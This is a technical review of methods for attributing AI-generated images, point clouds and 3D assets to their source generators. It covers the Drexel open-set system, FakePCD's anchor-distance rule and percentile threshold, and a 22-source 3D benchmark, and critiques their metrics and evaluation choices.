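The researchers do not explain how they chose $t$ for their main results, either in the paper or on their conference poster, *Open Set Synthetic Image Attribution*. They also do not report what share of known images this threshold accepts. The results describe a single trade-off between accepting and rejecting images, without a stated target such as 95 percent acceptance.

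Their formula for the rejection rate also differs slightly from the decision rule. The rule tests only the source nearest in plain distance, but the formula counts an image as rejected only if its divided distance exceeds $t$ for every source. For example, suppose $t=2$ and an image is 0.5 from A and 0.9 from B, with divided distances of 2.5 and 1.5. The rule labels the image "unknown" because A is nearest and 2.5 exceeds $t$, while the formula counts it as accepted because 1.5 does not. If the team computed the rates with the formula as written, the rule rejects at least as many images as they report.

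### Five known generators and two unseen ones

The known sources were four GANs (ProGAN, Projected GAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3) and Taming Transformer, which assembles images from a learned vocabulary of visual pieces. The unseen generators were StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion. Most generators came in several versions trained on different image collections. The team generated 10,000 images with each version and split them into 8,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

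Each image had an equal chance of staying uncompressed or being JPEG-compressed at one of five quality settings from 75 to 95. The team cropped images to 256 by 256 pixels instead of shrinking them, because resizing can destroy fine traces. Neither the known sources nor the test included real photographs, so the results do not show how the system would treat them.

For known generators, the team reported the F1 score, which for generator $k$ is

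$$F_{1,k}=\frac{2\,TP_k}{2\,TP_k+FP_k+FN_k}.$$

Here $TP_k$ is the number of images from generator $k$ that the system attributes to $k$, and $FN_k$ is the number it misattributes or rejects. $FP_k$ is the number of images from any other generator, known or unseen, that it attributes to $k$. Unlike known-source accuracy, this score also reflects errors on unseen generators, since each unseen image that passes the threshold lowers the score of the known generator it is attributed to.

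The team compared the system with three closed-set classifiers: RepMix, DCT-CNN and an ordinary ResNet-50. They also applied the distance rule to EXIF-Net and to Mayer and Stamm's forensic similarity network, two existing networks that compare traces in photographs.

| System | Average F1, known generators | StyleGAN rejected | Stable Diffusion rejected | Mean rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexel system | 0.900 | 48.4% | 80.6% | 64.5% |
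| ResNet-50 | 0.867 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RepMix | 0.791 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DCT-CNN | 0.750 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| EXIF-Net | 0.219 | 52.5% | 74.1% | 63.3% |
| Forensic similarity | 0.200 | 91.0% | 36.3% | 63.7% |

The zeros are guaranteed, because a closed-set classifier cannot output "unknown". This also lowers those classifiers' F1 scores, because every StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion image counts as a false positive for some known generator. The Drexel system's lead over ResNet-50, 0.900 to 0.867, therefore doesn't show that it is better at telling the five known generators apart, and ResNet-50 scored higher on three of them.

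The last two rows show why a rejection rate means little on its own. Both photograph networks rejected nearly as many images from unseen generators as the Drexel system did, but they could hardly identify the known generators. The Drexel system also named the correct generator for most images from known generators.

### What camera pretraining added

To measure the effect of pretraining, Fang and colleagues trained five encoders with and without it. They varied the threshold, plotted average F1 against the rejection rate and measured the area under the curve. Pretraining raised this area from 0.761 to 0.868 for MISLnet and by between 0.02 and 0.06 for the other four. Xception, a network designed for recognising objects, also reached 0.868, but the team chose MISLnet because it is lighter and may overfit less.

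All five encoders improved, which is good evidence that the extra stage helps, but weaker evidence that the camera task in particular is the reason. The pretrained encoders saw more images and trained for longer, and the team tried no other pretraining task for comparison. The curves also depend on how well the system rejects StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion, the same two generators used in the final results. These generators influenced the choice of encoder, so the final figures may be slightly optimistic.

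### Why StyleGAN was harder to reject

The system attributed more than half of the StyleGAN images to a known generator, but only about a fifth of the Stable Diffusion images. The natural explanation is that StyleGAN's images resemble those of its direct successors, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, which were both known. Mayer and Stamm had found something similar with cameras. Their system distinguished an iPhone 6 from an iPhone 6s only 26 percent of the time, probably because the two phones have similar hardware and image processing.

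However, StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion differ in training data as well as ancestry. The StyleGAN versions were trained on four image collections. Known generators had used three of these, and the fourth derives from CelebA, which ProGAN had used. An encoder that responded partly to the subject of an image, or to traces of the training collection, would also confuse StyleGAN with known sources more often than it would Stable Diffusion.

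The scores of the known generators don't settle the question. If most of the accepted StyleGAN images had been attributed to StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, those generators' F1 scores should have been lower than 0.875 and 0.969. ProGAN had the lowest score, 0.744, so many of the images may have been attributed to it. That would fit either explanation, because ProGAN is StyleGAN's predecessor and also shares its bedroom and car collections. The team did not publish which generators the accepted images were attributed to.

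A direct test would retrain the system without the generators related to StyleGAN, keep the image collections the same, and check whether the system then rejects more StyleGAN images. Testing more unseen generators would also help. Livne and colleagues drew ten generators at random from a pool of 27 and repeated the draw five times. Their finding on fine-tunes also points to a family effect.

### A second test in 2025

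Two of the three researchers tested the system again in *Forensic Self-Descriptions Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Azizpour and Stamm, 2025), using five known sources, one of them real photographs. The unseen generators were StyleGAN2, Stable Diffusion 3, DALL·E 3 and Firefly. Of the ten methods compared, the 2023 system had the highest accuracy on known sources, 98.8 percent, and its area under the OSCR curve was 0.852. Accuracy caps that area at 0.988, so most of the shortfall from 1 comes from confusing unseen generators with known ones.

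The two other open-set systems from 2023 did worse, with areas of 0.608 for Yang and colleagues' system and 0.555 for Abady and colleagues'. RepMix, which had scored zero for rejection in the first test, reached 0.741. Its embedding evidently already contained information about unseen generators, but RepMix had no way to use it in the first test.

Nguyen and colleagues' own method had the largest area, 0.913, with a slightly lower accuracy of 96.4 percent. It uses filters learned only from real photographs to remove the predictable content of an image. It then fits eight small filters to what remains, and their coefficients become the embedding. The known generators do not shape this embedding, so it cannot specialise in the differences between them. The method also replaces the single reference point and spread with a Gaussian mixture, which describes each source as several bell-shaped clusters.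 It rejects images that are unlikely under all of the mixtures. Because both the embedding and the description of each source changed, the comparison does not show how much the single reference point had lowered performance.

The newer method improves on the 2023 system but is much slower. It takes about nine seconds per image, while the 2023 system processes about 290 images a second, according to the paper's supplementary material.

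## A set of anchor examples per source: FakePCD for 3D point clouds

The Drexel system stores one average point for each known generator. FakePCD instead stores 100 example files for each known source and compares every new file with all of them. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (*FAKEPCD*, 2023) built it for 3D point clouds, for which they knew of no earlier attribution method, and presented it at the AsiaCCS security conference in July 2024.

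A point cloud is a list of points, each with x, y and z coordinates, that outline an object or a scene. Laser scanners and the lidar sensors of self-driving cars record data in this form, and generative models can produce it too. A bare point cloud has no colours or pixel grid, so a generator can leave its fingerprint only in where it places the points.

Qu and colleagues use hypothetical scenarios to show why the source of a point cloud matters. A client may order laser scans of real objects from a contractor who saves money by generating the clouds instead. The generated clouds may be inaccurate, and a model trained on them would learn the wrong shapes. An attacker who breaks into the network of a 3D-printing plant could replace the design of a part with a generated one that looks almost the same. Printing is sensitive to small deviations, so the part may be defective, and in an automated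 plant nobody may notice. In a military scenario, an attacker feeds fake aircraft into a drone's lidar.

Attribution helps the printing plant only if the replacement came from a generator. If someone copied and edited the original by hand, the plant needs to know which file derives from which. *GaussTrace* (Han, Luo and Wan, 2026) studies that question for another type of 3D model.

### Two rounds of training

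FakePCD can use either of two standard encoders, PointNet or DGCNN. PointNet computes 1,024 numbers for every point and keeps the maximum of each across all points, so the order of the points in the file doesn't matter. DGCNN also uses each point's position relative to its neighbours.

The researchers first train an ordinary classifier, in which the encoder feeds a small network with one output per known source. They train both parts with cross-entropy. With either encoder, the classifier reached an accuracy of 1.0 on new clouds from known sources with shapes that appeared in the training data. But it also assigned clouds from unseen generators to known sources with very high probabilities, so the researchers added a second round of training.

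In that round, the researchers replace the classifier with a small network that outputs an embedding of 128 numbers, and train with the supervised contrastive loss. They pair every training cloud with a copy that they have shifted, rotated or jittered (adding a little random noise to each point). The loss treats the copy as another file from the same source and pulls the two embeddings together, so the embedding should depend less on an object's position and orientation. Each batch holds only 20 clouds, which may be enough with four known sources.

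Qu and colleagues also tried leaving out the first round. Accuracy on known sources hardly changed, but the system rejected somewhat fewer clouds from unseen generators.

### Measuring against 400 anchors

After training, the researchers draw 100 clouds at random from the training files of each known source. With four sources, this makes an anchor set of 400. Let $C_k$ be the anchors of source $k$ and $f(x)$ the embedding of a new cloud $x$. The system computes the mean Euclidean distance to each source's anchors,

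$$d_k(x)=\frac1{|C_k|}\sum_{a\in C_k}\lVert f(x)-f(a)\rVert ,$$

and picks the source with the smallest mean. If that mean is at most the threshold $t$, the answer is this source. If it is larger, the answer is "unknown". One threshold serves all sources, and it comes from a percentile of the distances within the anchor set.

Suppose there are only three anchors per source and the threshold is 0.6. The system receives an airplane and measures these invented distances:

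| Known source | Distances to its three anchors | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 1.3 |
| PointFlow | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 |
| ShapeGF | 0.2, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Diffusion | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.1 |

PointFlow has the smallest mean, 0.5, which is below the threshold of 0.6, so the system attributes the airplane to PointFlow. The closest single anchor belongs to ShapeGF, but ShapeGF's other two anchors are far away. Averaging keeps one unusual anchor from determining the attribution. If a second airplane had means of 1.2, 0.75, 0.9 and 1.0, PointFlow would again be the nearest source, but its mean of 0.75 would exceed the threshold and the system would label the airplane "unknown".

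The mean distance to a set of anchors is not the same as the distance to their average. With $r_k$ the centroid of the $n$ anchors, squared distances obey

$$\frac1n\sum_{a\in C_k}\lVert f(x)-f(a)\rVert^2=\lVert f(x)-r_k\rVert^2+\frac1n\sum_{a\in C_k}\lVert f(a)-r_k\rVert^2 .$$

The last term is the source's spread, which doesn't depend on the new file. FakePCD averages plain distances, so the equation holds only approximately, but the spread still affects the score. A cloud exactly at a source's centroid scores 0.6 if the anchors lie 0.6 from the centroid on average, and 0.2 if they lie 0.2 from it. A common threshold is therefore more likely to reject genuine files from the source with the larger spread. The Drexel system divides by the spread to avoid this.

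Averaging also discards information about where the anchors lie. Suppose half of a generator's anchors are at position 0 on a line and half at position 2. A file at 0, where the generator's outputs do occur, and a file at 1, where they never occur, both have a mean distance of 1 to the anchors. Using a single centroid would be worse, because the centroid is at 1 and the file there would appear to match better. Comparing each file with its few nearest anchors would separate the two cases, and the system already stores everything this requires.

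### Six sources, one of them called real

The data comprise 99,280 point clouds of airplanes, cars, chairs, benches, cabinets and lamps, each with 2,048 points. Five generators produced 75,000 of them. The known sources were PointFlow, ShapeGF, Diffusion (a diffusion model for point clouds) and a collection of "real" clouds. The other two generators, PDGN (a GAN) and SetVAE (a variational autoencoder), were the unseen sources.

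These generators cannot switch between shapes, so FakePCD trained a new model for each shape. "PointFlow" therefore refers to a method rather than a single trained model, much as "StyleGAN2" did in the Drexel system. All the models for a given shape were trained on the same real point clouds, so a file's subject carries little information about its source. This avoids a weakness of the Drexel test.

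The "real" point clouds in FakePCD are points on the surfaces of computer-aided design models. Qu and colleagues took them from a part of ShapeNet and describe them as collected from the real world. But *ShapeNet* (Chang, Funkhouser and colleagues, 2015) gathered its models from online repositories, and the larger of its two main sources held 2.4 million models that users had designed themselves. A laser scanner captures only the sides that face it and adds measurement noise, so a genuine scan would look different from these anchors, and the system might reject it or attribute it to a generator. The experiments contain no scans, so the case of the dishonest contractor remains untested.

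### Results by shape

For its main test, FakePCD trained separate systems for airplanes, cars and chairs. Each cell below gives known-source accuracy followed by unknown-source recall.

| Method | Airplanes | Cars | Chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakePCD with PointNet | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.99 |
| FakePCD with DGCNN | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Supervised classifier | 0.93 / 0.00 | 0.93 / 0.00 | 0.87 / 0.00 |
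| Classifier on 2D projections | 0.66 / 0.04 | 0.88 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.73 |
| Siamese network with PointNet | 0.14 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.80 |
| Siamese network with DGCNN | 0.82 / 0.29 | 0.75 / 0.53 | 1.00 / 0.43 |

FakePCD rejects nearly every car and chair from the two unseen generators, PDGN and SetVAE, and identifies the source of at least 90 percent of those from known generators. For airplanes, it fails to identify the source of 18 percent of the known clouds and accepts between 22 and 27 percent of the unseen ones. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used clouds from PDGN and SetVAE to choose the threshold, and recall was lower on two other generators.

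FakePCD's F1 scores are higher than its accuracies but add little information. For unseen sources, they match $2r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the recall, so a recall of 0.78 gives an F1 score of about 0.87. This formula holds only when there are no false alarms, so the scores evidently leave out the known clouds that the system wrongly rejected. The abstract's upper figure of 0.98 for known sources is also an F1 score, and the highest accuracy was 0.96.

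Some errors are worse for the user than others. If the client of the dishonest contractor receives SetVAE airplanes and the system attributes them to PointFlow, the name is wrong but the client still learns that the clouds are synthetic. If the system attributes them to the real collection, the fraud succeeds. Both errors lower recall equally, and Qu and colleagues do not report how many unseen clouds passed as real.

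### Why the supervised classifier rejected nothing

The supervised classifier named known sources about as well as FakePCD did, and better for airplanes, but it rejected none of the clouds from PDGN and SetVAE. It would reject a cloud only if the probability of its top choice fell below a threshold. That threshold was the lowest probability that any training cloud had received for its true source, for example 0.95.

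The comparison is uneven because such a threshold accepts every training file by design, while FakePCD's threshold was tuned on clouds from the unseen generators. But a stricter threshold might not have helped the classifier. It failed to correctly attribute 7 to 13 percent of the known clouds, and most of these errors were probably rejections, since it distinguished known sources well in the closed-set test. If so, it assigned lower confidence to some known clouds than to any unseen one, and a stricter threshold would have rejected many more known clouds before it rejected the unseen ones.

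Cross-entropy makes this possible because it depends only on how well a file fits one source relative to the others. Suppose PointFlow's airplanes have slightly uneven wings and no other known source shares the flaw. The classifier will learn to assign PointFlow a higher probability as the wings get more uneven. If PDGN's wings are even more uneven, that probability rises further, although the airplane resembles nothing in PointFlow's training files. Its distance from those files also rises, so a distance-based rule would reject it. Contrastive training helps such a rule by pulling each source's files together in the embedding, which leaves more room for a new generator's files to fall outside the clusters.

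Qu and colleagues conclude that contrastive learning recognises unseen sources better than ordinary supervised training. Their experiment is stronger evidence for FakePCD as a whole than for the contrastive loss, because FakePCD differs from the classifier in both its training and its rejection score. The paper does not test the anchor rule on the encoder from the first round, which would have separated the two effects.

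The Siamese networks, which learned to judge whether two clouds came from the same source, give some independent support for contrastive training. They rejected at least a quarter of the unseen clouds for every shape, but they failed badly on airplanes. Their scores are hard to compare with the others because their task was simpler than choosing among four sources and "unknown". The researchers gave them one cloud from a known source and one from a new source, and asked only whether the sources matched. The classifier on 2D projections, which received each cloud as three flat images, did well on unseen sources only for chairs.

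### Airplanes that look like PointFlow's

Airplanes were harder because the embeddings of two generators overlap. In a two-dimensional plot, airplanes from the unseen generator SetVAE were hardly distinguishable from those of the known generator PointFlow. The recall figures pool equal numbers of clouds from SetVAE and PDGN. If the system rejected every PDGN airplane, it rejected only 56 percent of SetVAE's with the PointNet encoder and 46 percent with DGCNN. If it missed some of PDGN's, its rejection rate for SetVAE was higher.

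For each of its 1,024 features, PointNet keeps only the largest value across all points, so at most 1,024 of a cloud's 2,048 points contribute to the result. To see what the encoder responded to, Qu and colleagues traced these critical points and overlaid those of 100 clouds from each source. On real airplanes they cluster at the nose, wing tips and tail, while on airplanes from Diffusion more of them lie on the main body. The patterns of individual airplanes from PointFlow and SetVAE were sometimes indistinguishable.

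This confusion is between generators from different model families, unlike the confusion between StyleGAN and its successors or between a base model and its light fine-tunes. PointFlow is a normalising flow, which turns random noise into a shape through a chain of reversible steps, and SetVAE is a different kind of model with separately trained weights, but both learned from the same collection of airplanes. An unseen generator can thus be close to a known one from another family, and a platform could not have predicted the overlap from how the models are related. The overlap does not extend to every subject, since the system rejected practically all the cars and chairs from the same two generators.

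The two unseen generators, PDGN and SetVAE, could be told apart to some degree. FakePCD sorted the embeddings of their clouds into two clusters with a Gaussian mixture, which needs no labels. With the PointNet encoder, 75 percent of the chairs ended up in the right cluster. Accuracy exceeded 50 percent for all three shapes, but matching two clusters to two equally large sources in the more favourable way always gives at least 50 percent. The method also needed to be told the number of new sources, and it was applied to a set from which all clouds from known sources had already been removed.

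### New shapes and a shifted origin

FakePCD trains one system on airplanes, cars and chairs together, then tests it on benches, cabinets and lamps. The closed-set version's accuracy on these new shapes was between 0.68 and 0.92. In the open-set version, which can answer "unknown", accuracy on known sources fell to between 0.58 and 0.84. The highest open-set accuracy, 0.84, was for benches with the PointNet encoder, probably because benches resemble chairs.

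FakePCD failed on new shapes from unseen generators. Such clouds, like a lamp from PDGN, mostly landed close enough to a known source for the system to accept them, even though both the shape and the generator were unfamiliar. Distance in the embedding depends on what the encoder has learned to respond to, and an encoder trained on three shapes may not respond sensibly to a fourth. An archive of mixed objects would therefore need training clouds for each kind of object it holds, which with generators like these means training every known generator again for every shape.

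Accuracy also declined when the researchers shifted the point clouds of the test cars, especially by large amounts. Rotating or jittering the clouds left the results about the same. The training copies had included shifts, but this training did not make the embedding independent of position. Qu and colleagues suspect that shifted clouds land in a different part of the embedding space, which distorts all their distances to the anchors.

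A simple remedy would be to subtract the average position of the points from every cloud before encoding it, so that a cloud and its shifted copy become identical. This would also test whether the encoder has learned to recognise where each generator centres its clouds. The paper describes no step that gives all clouds a common centre and size, and each generator's published code may follow its own convention for both. If the encoder relies partly on such conventions, some of the high accuracy reflects how the software saves its files, and anyone could remove the clue by re-centring the cloud.

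### Twenty-two generators of finished 3D assets

People now generate more than bare point clouds. CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models used in games, videos and 3D printing, found in 2026 that one in six newly uploaded models was AI-generated, according to 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market*. Buyers who print models were especially concerned about quality, because a faulty model may break or fail to print. Only 4 percent of these buyers said AI "works well".

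Ma, Liang and Tao (2026), in *Who Generated This 3D Asset?*, extend attribution to 3D assets generated from a text prompt or a picture. They use 10,411 synthetic assets from 22 sources, taken from the collection that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled in *3DGen-Bench* to compare the quality of 3D generators. They add 440 assets that they describe as scans of real objects. The 22 sources cover 19 distinct models, because Point-E, Shap-E and GRM accept both text and images and count as two sources each.

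The system renders the object from four directions instead of working on the points directly. It renders each view once in colour and once as a map of which way the surface faces. It also uses 102 measurements of the geometry, such as the distribution of edge lengths, and a summary of the coarse and fine detail in each colour image. One network combines the evidence within each view, and another compares the views because some generators produce objects that look right from the front but collapse at the back. A final layer with one output per source makes the attribution.

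With all the training data, the system identified the right source for 97.22 percent of assets. With 1 percent of the data, fewer than five assets per source, it reached 77.17 percent. A simpler network that received the views as a single grid scored 92.93 percent with all the data and 54.52 percent with 1 percent of it, so comparing views explicitly helped most when examples were scarce. Accuracy also varied widely by source, and with 1 percent of the data the system recognised every asset from LucidDreamer but only 6.41 percent of those from DreamFusion.

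The system can also use the prompt behind an asset, but an investigator will rarely have it. Using 1 percent of the data, Ma and colleagues tested the system with prompts removed from both training and testing. Accuracy fell from 68.67 to 60.69 percent for assets made from text and from 82.49 to 78.72 percent for assets made from images, which suggests that most of the evidence is in the object itself.

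Some of the errors are again between related generators. In the published confusion matrix, whose error rates are consistent with the runs using 1 percent of the data, the system attributed 29 percent of the assets from Stable Zero123 to the related Zero123-XL, and 23 percent of the assets GRM made from text to GRM working from images. The largest share was the 46 percent of assets from the text version of Shap-E that it attributed to the text version of Point-E, which Ma and colleagues explain by the coarse, incomplete shapes both produce. With full data these errors mostly disappear, though Stable Zero123 remains the hardest image-based source to recognise, at 87.5 percent. Labelled examples evidently allow the network to separate even closely related generators. The system has no examples from an unseen generator, so the runs with very little data probably better indicate how often it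 would mistake an unseen generator for a related known one.

FakePCD includes an "unknown" class alongside its 22 sources to cover unseen generators. But none of its tests holds out a generator, so the 97.22 percent accuracy is closed-set, and the paper reports no recall on unseen generators. It also does not specify which files, if any, represented "unknown" during training. The network learns with cross-entropy and has no distance rule, so if no training file is labeled "unknown", every file lowers the output for that class and the trained network will almost never predict it.

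The missing test would be easy to run on this benchmark. One could remove Stable Zero123 from training, keep Zero123-XL, and count how many Stable Zero123 assets the system rejects, then repeat this for a generator without close relatives. Current generators could also be tested as unseen sources, since all 22 sources in the benchmark date from 2024 or earlier. *Native and Compact Structured Latents for 3D Generation* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, introduced TRELLIS.2, which produces a detailed, textured object in about a minute.

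## How FakePCD chooses its percentile and how well the choice transfers

FakePCD attributes a point cloud to the nearest known source unless the cloud's mean distance to that source's anchors exceeds a threshold $t$. Qu and colleagues compute the threshold from the anchors in three steps.

1. For each known source $k$, average the embeddings of its 100 anchors to get the centroid $r_k$, and measure how far each anchor lies from it.
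2. Pick a percentile $P$, the same for every source, and find the $P$-th percentile $q_k(P)$ of each source's distances.
3. Use the smallest of these values as the threshold for all sources:

$$t=\min_k q_k(P).$$

Suppose the two known sources, PointFlow and ShapeGF, have 95th percentiles of 0.4 and 0.9. The threshold is then 0.4. A ShapeGF cloud 0.6 from its own centroid is ordinary for ShapeGF, but the system rejects it because PointFlow's clouds resemble one another more closely. If 60 of ShapeGF's 100 anchors lie more than 0.4 from their centroid, the system will reject at least about 60 percent of new ShapeGF clouds, even though $P$ is 95.

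Taking the smallest value protects recall on unseen sources. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would accept a cloud that lies 0.7 from PointFlow, farther than almost any cloud PointFlow produces. Separate thresholds, 0.4 for PointFlow and 0.9 for the other source, would suit both. Qu and colleagues mention this option but use a single threshold for simplicity.

A single threshold also makes the known sources depend on one another, because adding a source can lower the threshold but never raise it. If someone adds a source with a percentile of 0.2 without changing the encoder, the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.2. The system then rejects more clouds from PointFlow and ShapeGF, although neither generator has changed.

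### Two distances that do not match

The threshold comes from distances to a centroid, but the system compares it with a new point cloud's mean distance to the anchors. Qu and colleagues do not discuss this difference. The analysis below applies their formulas to invented numbers and does not report their experimental results.

For any cloud $x$ and a source with $n$ anchors, the triangle inequality gives

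$$\lVert f(x)-r_k\rVert=\Big\lVert\frac1n\sum_{a\in C_k}\big(f(x)-f(a)\big)\Big\rVert\le\frac1n\sum_{a\in C_k}\lVert f(x)-f(a)\rVert=d_k(x).$$

The mean distance to the anchors is therefore never smaller than the distance to the centroid. The two distances are nearly equal for a cloud far from the source, because all the anchors then lie in about the same direction from it. The difference can be large for a cloud in the middle of the anchors, where genuine files tend to fall.

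For example, a source in a two-dimensional embedding might have four anchors, at $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The centroid is $(0,0)$, and every anchor lies exactly 1 from it, so the threshold is 1 whatever percentile $P$ the designer picks. A new file at $(0.5,0)$ is closer to the centroid than any anchor is, but the system rejects it because its distances to the four anchors are 0.5, 1.5, 1.12 and 1.12, which average 1.06. The system accepts only a file exactly at the centroid and would reject even one that coincided with an anchor, since that file's mean distance to the four anchors would be 1.21.

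Scoring the anchors in the same way as new files fixes this. Each anchor lies 2, 1.41 and 1.41 from the other three, an average of 1.61. With a threshold of 1.61, the system accepts the file at $(0.5,0)$ and any new file at the same position as an anchor. Each anchor's average must exclude the anchor itself, because its distance of zero to itself would make its score too low.

Statisticians call this approach leave-one-out or the jackknife. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, apply it to detectors that have too little data for a separate calibration set. They call the result approximate, because the argument for the exact guarantee no longer holds when the same files are used for both fitting and calibration. With 100 anchors, leaving one out hardly changes the average, so the approximation should be reasonable for this part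 of the problem.

### Why the rule can still work

A file exactly at the centroid has a score equal to the anchors' average distance from the centroid, so the system can accept files around the centroid only if the threshold is higher than that average. In the example with four anchors, all the distances are the same, so the percentile equals the average and the system can't accept those files. Distances in real clusters are rarely so even, and if most anchors lie close together and a few lie far out, the 95th percentile can be well above the average.

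Suppose the source has 16 more anchors, all at $(0,0)$. The centroid doesn't move, and the 95th percentile of the 20 distances is still 1, but the average distance falls to 0.2. The file at $(0.5,0)$ now has a mean distance of 0.61, so the system accepts it. If new files from this source are distributed like the anchors, the system accepts the 80 percent that fall at the centre, which score 0.2, and rejects the 20 percent that fall at the outer positions, which score 1.04.

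In this example, the system accepts 80 percent of known-source files with $P$ at 95. With $P$ at 75, the threshold is zero and the system rejects everything. With only the four outer anchors, it accepts no known-source files at any $P$. A higher $P$ makes the system more lenient, but users cannot predict the acceptance rate from $P$ alone, because the rate also depends on the shape of the clusters and on which source is the tightest. They have to tune $P$ by checking the results.

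### Anchors from the training files

The anchors are also training files, which probably makes the threshold stricter still. In *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe the same problem in regression and construct an extreme case in which prediction intervals based on training errors never contain the right answer.

Leaving an anchor out of its own average does not solve this, because the encoder has still been trained on it. Full leave-one-out would require retraining the encoder 400 times, leaving out a different anchor each time. Barber and colleagues prove that a refined version of this procedure, which also applies each retrained model to the new case, covers at least 90 percent of new cases when the target is 95 percent. Their proof is for regression, and Hennhöfer and Preisach claim no such guarantee for anomaly detection.

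A separate calibration set would be much less demanding. Qu and colleagues generated 4,000 clouds per generator for each of the three main shapes and used 2,400 of them (60 percent) for training. Holding back 100 of these would remove about 4 percent of the training data. The anchors could stay as they are, and the system would score the held-back clouds against them exactly as it scores new clouds, which the procedure of Hennhöfer and colleagues requires. With a separate threshold for each source, $P$ would then be close to a true acceptance rate.

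### Tuning on the sources that were meant to be unseen

For each shape, Qu and colleagues instead chose $P$ by running the system on 100 random clouds from the test set with different values and keeping the one that gave the best trade-off between known and unseen sources. They then applied this value to the rest of the test set. Because the test set included clouds from the two unseen generators, PDGN and SetVAE, the choice of $P$ used data from sources that the system was supposed to reject without prior examples.

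The best $P$ for airplanes was 75 with the PointNet encoder and 85 with DGCNN. For cars it was 95 with both encoders, and for chairs 90 with PointNet and 95 with DGCNN. For benches, cabinets and lamps, which were absent from training, it was 70 or 75. A low $P$ makes sense for these new shapes because their point clouds from unseen generators mostly landed close to a known source, so only a strict threshold could reject many of them. A strict threshold also rejects more point clouds from known sources.

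For cars, raising $P$ increases accuracy on known sources but lowers recall on unseen ones, and Qu and colleagues found the best balance at 95. The unseen generators' cars lie so far from the known sources that a lenient threshold barely lowers recall. For airplanes, the accuracy and recall curves cross between 75 and 80. A higher $P$ would accept many more of the unseen generators' airplanes, and a lower one would reject many more genuine airplanes.

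As the threshold rises, the system attributes more clouds to known sources and rejects fewer, so recall on unseen sources must fall. The paper gets this direction right in its earlier description of the curves for cars, but when it later discusses these curves, it states that recall on unseen sources rises because the system attributes more clouds to known sources.

The paper does not define the "optimal" trade-off either. Weighting both kinds of error equally is a natural choice for a benchmark but may not suit a user. A printing plant that receives thousands of genuine designs for every generated one would probably want a higher $P$ for airplanes, since otherwise most of its alarms would be false. The sample was also small for this purpose. If the six sources were equally represented among the 100 clouds, only about 33 came from unseen generators, so each of those clouds accounted for about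 three percentage points of the estimated recall.

The published accuracies allow a rough check of the rule, because known-source accuracy cannot be much higher than $P$ percent unless new clouds lie closer to their centroid than the training anchors do. The system names a known source correctly only if the cloud's mean distance to that source's anchors is at most $t$. The cloud's distance to their centroid is then also at most $t$, and $t$ is at most that source's own percentile. Only about $P$ percent of the anchors lie that close.

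For cars and chairs, accuracy was within about one percentage point of this ceiling. Clusters with a compact core and a few outliers could explain that, because the two distances are nearly equal for the outliers. But for airplanes with the PointNet encoder, $P$ was 75 and accuracy was 82 percent. Random variation in the choice of anchors would typically move the ceiling, averaged over four sources, by only about two points. Perhaps the new airplanes lay closer to their centroids than the training airplanes, which would be odd, or perhaps the experiments computed the threshold somewhat differently from the paper's description.

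### Two more generators

A user who wants to reject unseen generators usually has no examples of them to tune on. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a second test on two more generators, GPointNet and SoftFlow. They generated 1,000 airplanes, cars and chairs with each and left every $P$ unchanged. The last column of the table shows the result, pooled over the two generators.

| Shape and encoder | $P$ | Known-source accuracy | Recall on PDGN and SetVAE (used for tuning) | Recall on GPointNet and SoftFlow (not used) |
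|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes, PointNet | 75 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Airplanes, DGCNN | 85 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Cars, PointNet | 95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Cars, DGCNN | 95 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Chairs, PointNet | 90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Chairs, DGCNN | 95 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

Recall was lower on the new generators in all six cases. It ranged from 0.73 to 1.00 on the generators used for tuning and from 0.41 to 0.81 on the new ones. The average fell from 0.92 to 0.55, so the system attributed almost half of the new generators' point clouds to a known source.

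Qu and colleagues take the result as a sign that FakePCD may generalise to more unseen sources with the thresholds already chosen. In their conclusion, they are more cautious and describe the threshold as still effective on the new generators "although in a limited capacity". They also list the dependence on a validation set as a limitation and call it often unrealistic in practice. The cautious reading fits the numbers better. The distances still carry some information about new generators, since FakePCD rejects their output more often than that of known sources. With DGCNN, it rejected 43 percent of the new generators' chairs and at most 4 percent of the known sources' chairs. For airplanes with PointNet, the difference is smaller, 41 percent against at most 18.

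The paper's main text overstates the result. It reports F1 scores from 0.71 to 0.90, but three of the six scores in the appendix are lower, at 0.58, 0.60 and 0.68. For unseen sources, these F1 scores depend only on recall and are higher than it, so a recall of 0.41 becomes an F1 of 0.58. The appendix text also attributes the best recall, 0.81, to cars, while its table lists that figure under chairs. If the text is right, the figures for cars and chairs in the last column above may need to be swapped.

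### What the drop in recall comes from

The drop may have occurred because tuning $P$ on PDGN and SetVAE inflated the first set of results, or because GPointNet and SoftFlow are harder to reject. The results for cars suggest the second explanation. Cars use a $P$ of 95, which a designer might well have picked by convention with no unseen examples, so the tuning gave them little advantage. Their recall still fell from 1.00 to 0.55 with PointNet and from 0.99 to 0.51 with DGCNN.

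Tuning mattered more for airplanes. With PointNet, Qu and colleagues lowered $P$ to 75, giving up some accuracy on known sources to reject more airplanes from PDGN and SetVAE. The lower threshold rejected a smaller share of airplanes from the new generators, with a recall of only 0.41. A user who followed the same procedure would lose accuracy on genuine airplanes and still miss most airplanes from generators like the new ones.

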